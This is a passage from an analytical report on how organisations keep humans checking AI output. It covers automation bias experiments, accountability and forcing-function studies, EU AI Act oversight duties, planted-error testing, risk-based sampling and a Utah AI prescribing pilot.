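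Researchers can measure how often AI tools hallucinate by choosing the questions themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI tools sold for legal research. Those tools are now old, and the figures don't show how many of the errors a lawyer would have caught.

### Warning people or telling them they are responsible

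Experimenters know how many errors they planted, and they can warn some people and not others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran an early experiment of this kind on responsibility, published in 2000 as *Accountability and automation bias*, in which people used an automated aid in a flight simulation. Holding them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to check the instruments instead of relying on the aid alone. An office worker accountable only for the number of drafts she finished would have a reason to check less.

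*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes another flight simulation, in which researchers explained automation bias to some participants and encouraged them to verify the system's output. These participants did better than others who only received prompts to verify. This result is consistent with the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review that instructions could not prevent automation bias, because an instruction can reduce a bias without removing it.

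Kupfer and colleagues compared a warning with a statement of responsibility. Participants used an AI-based dashboard to choose which job applicants should advance. One group received general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and a third was told that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers recorded how intensively people checked the applicants' data.

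People warned about errors checked more than the group given general information. People told they were responsible did not check more than that group, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more also tended to pick more suitable applicants, but this correlation may partly reflect that diligent people are good at both.

The checking rule may explain why the warning worked better. A warning raises a person's estimate of *p*, the probability of an error, while a statement of responsibility is meant to raise *L*, the loss if the error gets through. But whatever the researchers told them, the participants lost nothing if a poor applicant went forward, so *L* may have stayed close to zero. They may also have already assumed that they were responsible for their decisions. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired could react differently.

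Warnings also have limits. Faulty alerts misled most of Lyell and colleagues' medical students despite a warning, and flawed suggestions misled doctors despite their AI training, though the warning and the training may each have helped a little. A warning's effect probably also fades. Someone who hears once that a tool makes mistakes, and then sees forty drafts with no apparent fault, will tend to believe the drafts.

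### Having to justify the check to a manager

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) tested monitoring accountability directly in six experiments with 1,370 participants. They use "AI complacency" to mean intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. This is narrower than automation complacency, since many people who check too little don't intend to.

In each experiment, participants imagined themselves in a service job and read the facts they needed. They then reviewed AI output that contradicted the facts or left something out. Some read that they must verify all the content thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions before it went to the client. Others read that they were responsible only for basic verification and that no manager would review the content.

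| Study | Job | Planted error | Extra complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Social media posts for a clothes shop | One post says the shop never closes, another promises free shipping on all orders | 0.30 |
| 1B | Report on customer reviews | Says customers liked the colour options, which no review mentioned | 0.20 |
| 2 | Email for a car dealer's sale | Says an online-only deal is also valid in the showroom | 0.29 |
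| 3 | Refund request | Leaves out the customer's missing charger | 0.16 |
| 4 | Clinic schedule | Leaves out the break that a doctor asked for | 0.14 |
| 5 | Letter on a warranty claim | Blames the customer's power supply for a possible manufacturing defect | 0.32 |

The last column shows how much higher participants scored on complacency for each point by which they felt less accountable. The link was statistically significant every time, including in Study 1B, where all 160 participants worked in retail. The results are impressively consistent, but they establish less than Le and Kunz suggest.

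The researchers call their design a causally identified test. Random assignment would justify this if they had compared the two groups' complacency, but their main analyses use participants' ratings of how accountable they felt. These ratings depend on personality as well as on the instructions. Conscientious people, for example, may feel accountable for everything and also report that they check carefully. In Study 1A, the instructions raised felt accountability by only 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. If complacency changes by 0.30 points for each point of felt accountability, that implies a change in complacency of about 0.13 points. In Study 2, the instructions had a much larger effect on felt accountability, 2.76 points, which implies a change in complacency of about 0.8 points.

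The two sets of instructions also differ in more than accountability, because one told participants to check thoroughly and the other said basic checking was enough. Participants in the second group who checked less were partly doing what the imaginary employer had asked. An experiment that gave everyone the same instruction to check, and told only half of them that a manager would ask about it, would separate the effect of accountability from the effect of being told how much to check.

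Participants also reported their own complacency, but Le and Kunz recorded whether they accepted the wrong outputs, and complacent participants did so more often. They were no more likely to accept the correct posts in Study 1A, so they weren't just accepting everything. Accountability affected these decisions only indirectly, because people who felt less accountable were more complacent. If someone had a 50% chance of accepting the post about opening hours, feeling one point less accountable would raise that chance to about 54% through greater complacency. The instructions changed how accountable people felt by less than half a point.

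Accountability had no significant link with the decisions apart from this route. For the post about free shipping, the remaining link ran in the opposite direction and was larger than the indirect effect, though it could easily be due to chance. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that people who feel accountable say they are less complacent, but weak evidence that accountability raises the catch rate.

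Study 3 is the most relevant to cognitive load. Besides accountability, Le and Kunz varied the complexity of the refund procedure, by describing its five steps in more or less detail, and the load, by telling participants that they had several urgent tasks or only a few requests. These are the effects of feeling one point less accountable on complacency, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Low load | High load |
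|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.30) | 0.00 (−0.22 to 0.23) |
| High complexity | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.33) | 0.37 (0.15 to 0.59) |

Low accountability clearly raised complacency only when complexity and load were both high. Load and complexity each had almost no effect on complacency on their own. This suggests that a busy person with a complicated task checks less when nobody will ask about it. Like the prescribing experiment, this experiment doesn't support the idea that busy people check less in general.

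If that is right, accountability matters most for overloaded staff. Darley and Batson's averages weakly suggested that moral reminders, by contrast, had the most effect on students with time to spare. The difference could be real, because a reminder gives a hurried person one more thing to care about, while knowing that a manager will ask questions later changes the consequences of skipping the check.

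I wouldn't want a firm to plan around this, though, because only 279 participants were spread over eight conditions and the interaction only just reached statistical significance. The high load was also imaginary, since participants read about urgent tasks but didn't have to do any. The check therefore took them no more time than it took anyone else, and they had no other task to keep in mind while they read the refund report.

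When participants in Le and Kunz's Study 4 read that the clinic's staff depended on each other's work, the more complacent ones were less willing to oversee the AI's output, but complacency made no difference when they read that they worked alone. Le and Kunz suggest that people in a team expect somebody else to notice problems. The Delaware brief passed through three people, and at first the lawyer who signed it blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check.

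In Study 5, some participants read that the company would evaluate how well they followed its procedure for warranty claims, whatever the result. Others read that it would evaluate the result, including whether the customer was satisfied. More complacent participants were more prone to commission errors when the company evaluated procedure (0.43 points for each point of complacency), but there was no clear link when it evaluated results (−0.09, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.21).

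Judging people on results weakened the connection between complacency and error, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their overall tendency to commit errors. The finding seems to conflict with Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability research, which favoured holding people accountable for how they reach a decision. But following a procedure is different from justifying one's reasoning. An analyst can truthfully tick "figures checked" after glancing at them, but would find it much harder to bluff if her manager asked where the 14% came from.

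Outcome accountability also depends on somebody discovering the error. If the client never learns that northern growth was 4%, nobody will hold the analyst accountable. Court penalties have the same weakness, and they also depend heavily on what a lawyer does after getting caught. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. The prospect of leniency gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors, but less reason to check for them.

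### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into law for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit decisions, education and the administration of justice. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override the output and stop the system.

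*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act's design requirements fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. Article 14 doesn't require a recruiter to be free of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

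Most of this does not apply yet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) gives the dates as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

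Article 4 of the Act also sets a duty on AI literacy, which covers ordinary office tools as well as high-risk systems. The 2024 text required providers and employers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently. In its 2025 Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to *encourage* such measures. Employers therefore need to consult the amended article rather than the 2024 wording, which many guides still quote.

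Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, doubts that regulators can tell whether oversight works. They can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person would catch an error. He cites the automation bias in Wang and colleagues' knee-scan experiment, but the Delaware firm is a better illustration, because a regulator inspecting its policy and training records in December 2025 would have found everything in order.

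A regulator could ask for better evidence. For example, a company could plant errors in a sample of outputs and report what share its reviewers recognised. Article 14 doesn't specify such a test.

### Who takes the blame

Critics object that a duty to check can shift blame for a badly designed system onto the reviewer. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

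The analyst could easily end up in this position. She would need eight hours a day to check forty drafts properly, and her firm allows two. If the firm makes her sign for all forty, it can say that a qualified person approved every report. When the missing lease comes to light, her signature is on the report, even though the firm chose the tool, the number of drafts and the time allowed. More accountability would make her more anxious and might get her to use the two hours better, but she would still need six more hours to check every draft properly.

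In the Delaware case, the judge treated the firm's policy and training as exceptional circumstances and held only the individual responsible. The case fits the objection less well than it first appears to, because he had plenty of control. He chose to use the tool, could have read the cases, and was senior enough to delay the checking or do it himself. The paralegal he first blamed is closer to what Elish had in mind.

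Defenders of a duty to check can reply that somebody has to answer for the output, and that the professional is often the only one who can compare it with the evidence. The AI company has never seen the analyst's notes, and the client can't know that a lease is missing. If the analyst could blame the tool for every error, she would have less reason to check its output. Professionals also sell their judgement, and a client who pays for a lawyer's signature reasonably expects that a lawyer has read the cases.

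This is a good argument for giving the reviewer some of the responsibility, but not all of it. The law already divides it to some extent. Article 14 covers the system's design, Article 26 covers the reviewer's training and authority, and under Opinion 512, managing lawyers should set policies. None of these sets a minimum time for a check, which the analyst lacks.

A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could have done. The analyst should answer for the 14% if she had twelve minutes, the spreadsheet and permission to hold the report back. If her firm's targets left her three minutes, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set them. The developer should answer for a tool that hides where its figures came from. This would also put pressure on the people who can change the workload. If only the analyst were fined, they could still send her forty more drafts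 the next day.

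## Ways of organising work so that errors are caught

Accountability gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't make checking quicker or errors easier to see. Employers can also change the work so that checks take less effort or are harder to skip, people stay attentive to a tool that usually works, or there is less to review. Researchers have run good experiments on reducing the effort of checks and on forcing people to do them. Most experiments on attention used simulated control rooms, and hardly anyone has tested limits on the amount people review.

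### Making checks cheaper

Early experiments mostly found that explaining an AI's answers didn't help people catch its mistakes, and some found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that those explanations took too much effort to check. For example, an AI might explain its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list takes people about as much work as making the estimate themselves, so they have little reason to do it.

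In one experiment, participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice. Others also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Solving a maze that size is slow, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly quick. When the researchers wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw only the AI's choice.

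These results fit the checking rule, because a drawn route makes the answer easier to check. In another of the five studies, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. So people reject answers they can plainly see are wrong. But a tool that can mark its own mistakes could presumably correct them instead.

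Explanations at work are seldom as easy to check as a line through a maze, because a language model can give a fluent reason for a false figure. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that a generated rationale may not describe how the system reached its answer, so the rationale needs checking too. If the analyst's AI assistant explains the 14% with a paragraph about strong demand in the north, she has more to read and the figure is no easier to check. If it shows which two spreadsheet cells it used and how it combined them, she can find the mistake in seconds. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes research in which people were better able to verify a data analysis when the AI split it into steps and assumptions that they could edit.

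Links to sources are the most familiar way to make checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 Americans answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Each AI answer came with an explanation, three links to real and mostly accurate web pages, both, or neither.

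| What came with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Links on their own helped people in both cases. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the benefit when the AI was wrong. (All the figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong without help.)

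The main weakness of links is that people often don't open them. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were still right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those people also spent about twice as long on each question. Links made people more confident in their answers even when the AI was wrong, so they can reassure a reader who opens none of them.

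Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, which means Brazil has roughly half of the continent's people. People were right 30% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 17% when it was consistent. This supports Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument, since figures in an explanation give the reader something to check. But about 70% of people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved.

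Links can't help with the missing warehouse lease, because the draft has no sentence about it to link. To catch omissions, the analyst needs a list of every item in her notes and where it appears in the draft. An entry reading "not used" beside the lease would be hard to miss. The AI could produce this list, but she would have to check that it was complete. The idea seems easy to test.

A tool can also mark its low-confidence answers. This adds almost no work for the reader, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a version of their AI that displayed its confidence whenever it was uncertain, and people did no better with it than with explanations alone. The knee-scan AI's confidence display didn't protect clinicians from its least confident diagnoses either. Marking uncertainty also doesn't flag errors the tool makes with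 high confidence, and may draw attention away from them. It is probably more useful for helping a manager decide which outputs need a second reader than for warning the first reader.

### Making checks harder to skip

People often ignore easy checks, so some designers make them compulsory. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person think before they can go on. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one version, people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer. In the third, the AI's answer appeared only if they asked for it. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

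| People who chose the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing steps worked about equally well. When the AI was wrong, they more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right, although people with no AI still did much better. But the steps made almost no difference to overall accuracy (second row of the table).

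Together, the two rows imply that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the other three-quarters must have fallen from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would add about one right answer per 100 questions and lose nearly five. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and people might behave differently with a better tool, but it suggests keeping forced checks for work where a missed error does far more harm than a needless change.

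People who liked and trusted their version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Other researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that users dislike the designs that work, which is true but easy to exaggerate. On five-point scales, average preference was 3.6 with forcing and 3.8 without it, and average trust was 3.7 and 3.9, but neither difference was statistically significant. People liked the version with no AI least. They found the forcing versions more complex but no more difficult.

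But they used each design for only 13 questions. A 30-second wait before each of the analyst's 40 drafts would add 20 minutes to her day, and she would probably spend most of that time reading email.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement ingredient, from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups got much better at finding the ingredient to remove. *AI Watchdog* describes a later experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need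 for cognition, so a forcing step that works for meals may not work for a harder judgement.

None of these tasks involved a long document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to the analyst's work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed a language model's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

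People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often. They did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than people who answered no questions, which is the comparison an employer would care about. The extra questions didn't measurably raise cognitive load on the NASA-TLX. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although that group accepted faulty drafts most often.

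Even this modest result is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their model gave the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions. The model also showed people doing better on drafts with errors than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw figures. This may be because the model's outcome was coded backwards, in which case the assumptions questions would look better than the raw comparison suggests. Dropouts may also have skewed the result. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but only 45 finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the group without questions. If the less patient people gave up, those who remained would have looked more careful whatever effect the questions had.

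A checkpoint is a simpler kind of forcing, in which the software won't continue until a person approves the work so far. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool for reviewing research literature that has built-in checkpoints. After 63 people, mostly researchers and students, tried it for about 15 minutes, 35% reported high trust in unchecked AI summaries. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to report more of this trust. The survey didn't record whether people checked the work at the checkpoints, but they could pass one by clicking "approve", and someone who already trusts a summary has little reason to do more.

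Before she opens the draft, the analyst could adapt the answer-first design by listing the five or six things the client most needs to know. The lease would probably be on her list, so she would notice that the draft left it out. Writing the list takes a few minutes and gives her something to compare the draft with. The method would fail if she skimmed the draft first, as a busy person easily might. It also wouldn't help her check the 14% unless she wrote down a guess about northern growth.

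### Keeping attention on a tool that usually works

People check less after a long run of good outputs, so trainers sometimes arrange for them to see the tool fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this kind of training with 24 people who supervised a simulated process plant, using an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone was told that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although some of their checking was still incomplete.

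This seems to contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which concluded that training could not prevent automation bias, and Manzey co-wrote both papers. But Bahner and colleagues measured how much people checked, while automation bias also includes failing to weigh what they find. Training with failures might have helped the students in Manzey's later life-support experiment who skipped some readings, but most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had already opened them all. The training also reduced the problem without removing it, as did Kupfer and colleagues' explanations of automation bias. An employer should expect such training to make people open more files, but shouldn't assume that they will take in the contents.

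The effect of a single training session will probably fade as reviewers see more good outputs. Planted errors can repeat the lesson during ordinary work. Somebody puts a faulty output into the queue, records whether the reviewer notices, and tells the reviewer soon afterwards. Airport security services do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In the analyst's firm, a colleague could alter one figure in one draft a week. The analyst would then learn about her misses within a day, rather than when a client complained.

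Nobody seems to have tested whether planted errors raise the catch rate for AI-written documents. The case for using them rests on experiments like Bahner's and on their letting a firm estimate its reviewers' catch rate, which it can't otherwise know. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 69%. At 12 minutes a check, reviewing 100 planted errors takes 20 hours.

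Planted errors have other problems:

- The person who plants them will tend to choose errors that are easy to make, such as a changed number. A reviewer can become very good at finding those and still miss every absent lease.
- They make errors more common than they really are. Adding 100 faulty drafts to 2,000 drafts with 20 real errors raises the error rate from 1% to nearly 6%. This may keep reviewers alert, but their catch rate would then be a poor guide to how they behave when the planting stops.
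- If a reviewer misses one, somebody else has to remove it before it reaches the client.

Managers can also spoil the exercise by using the results to punish people. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a similar point about records of how clinicians reason with AI. If clinicians think somebody may later use the record to judge them, they will hide their doubts. Reviewers who fear a bad score might start to reject anything slightly odd, which raises the catch rate but also discards good outputs. A firm should therefore count needless rejections too.

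Giving the task back to the person for a while can also restore attention. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator while automation monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, participants noticed few of the automation's failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes, and after the automation took over again, they caught more of its failures.

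Switching people between automatic and manual control on a fixed schedule may work about as well as timing the switches to each person's state. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had 40 students monitor one automated system while another task, tracking a target, switched between automatic and manual control. For some students, their own brain activity triggered the switches. Others got the same schedule of switches regardless of their brain activity, and performed about as well. In a second experiment, some participants pressed a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. They did worse on another of their tasks than people who had the same schedule without the button, and reported a higher workload. In these experiments, people took back the tracking task and not the one they were monitoring, so the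 findings don't test the 1996 result. But they suggest that a fixed schedule is better than having people decide, while they are busy, when to take over.

For the analyst, returning the task might mean writing every tenth report without AI. If a report takes her four hours alone and one hour with the tool, her average time per report would rise from 60 to 78 minutes. That is a substantial increase, but she would keep a sense of what northern growth normally looks like and where leases turn up in her notes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes periodic work without AI for clinicians, mainly to find out whether they can still reason independently, but it doesn't report a test. In an office, such a rule would probably fail in the first busy week, when somebody postpones the tenth report.

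### Limiting how much people review

A firm can cap the number of outputs each person reviews. For the analyst, who has two hours a day for checking, the cap would be ten drafts. Any other drafts must wait, go to somebody else or go out unchecked. A cap gives reviewers time to check carefully but doesn't ensure that they do. The medical students studied by Lyell and colleagues often checked too little even without a time limit. The firm could plant errors to test whether reviewers were using the extra time to check.

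If a firm can't check everything, it can check a sample. Suppose an AI tool produces 2,000 outputs and 20 of them (1%) are wrong. A random 5% sample contains 100 outputs and, on average, only one of the 20 errors. There is about a 36% chance that it contains none. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, they will find no errors about 54% of the time, and 19 or all 20 errors will usually get through.

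Checking a small random sample is therefore a poor way to catch errors. It is somewhat better for estimating how common they are, but it is easy to read too much into a sample with no errors. If a tool got 3% of its outputs wrong, 2,000 outputs would contain 60 errors, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

The same 100 checks can catch far more errors if the firm knows where errors are likely. Suppose half of the 20 errors are in the 100 outputs that look riskiest, perhaps because they use unusual data or the tool reported low confidence.

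| How the firm uses 100 checks | Errors among the outputs checked | Errors caught at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1 | 0.6 |
| The 100 riskiest outputs | 10 | 6 |
| 80 of the riskiest, 20 at random from the rest | About 8 | About 5 |

Sampling by risk works only as well as the ranking. If the tool is confidently wrong about something, its errors will be ranked as low risk, and a firm that checks only risky outputs may never find them. The plan in the last row of the table catches about one fewer error but provides some information about the outputs ranked as low risk. Twenty random checks will rarely find an error in any one batch, but over many batches they would show whether the ranking was missing a lot. A firm should also rank outputs by the harm an error would do. The Swedish mammography trial is the best evidence that sorting work by risk can succeed in practice, although at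 least one radiologist still read every mammogram in that trial.

A pilot in Utah reduces physician review as the number of patients grows. Since October 2026, the state has let Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

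Having the physician approve prescriptions in advance protects the first 100 patients if the physician is paying attention, but 100 cases give only a rough idea of how often the AI errs. If 1% of patients got a wrong prescription, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the first 100. Over 500 patients, that chance falls below 1%, so the later reviews provide much better evidence. In those reviews, however, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician spots the mistake. That is more acceptable here than for most drugs, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The weekly sample's ability to find errors depends on its size, as in the 5% example.

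The schedule is sensible in principle, but the pilot is too new to show how well it works. Approving 99 sound prescriptions in a row could lead a physician to stop checking them carefully, so it would be worth planting a few wrong ones among the first 100. Also, 500 good decisions are evidence only about the AI that made them, so if the company replaces the model after the 500th patient, the physician should probably go back to approving every prescription.
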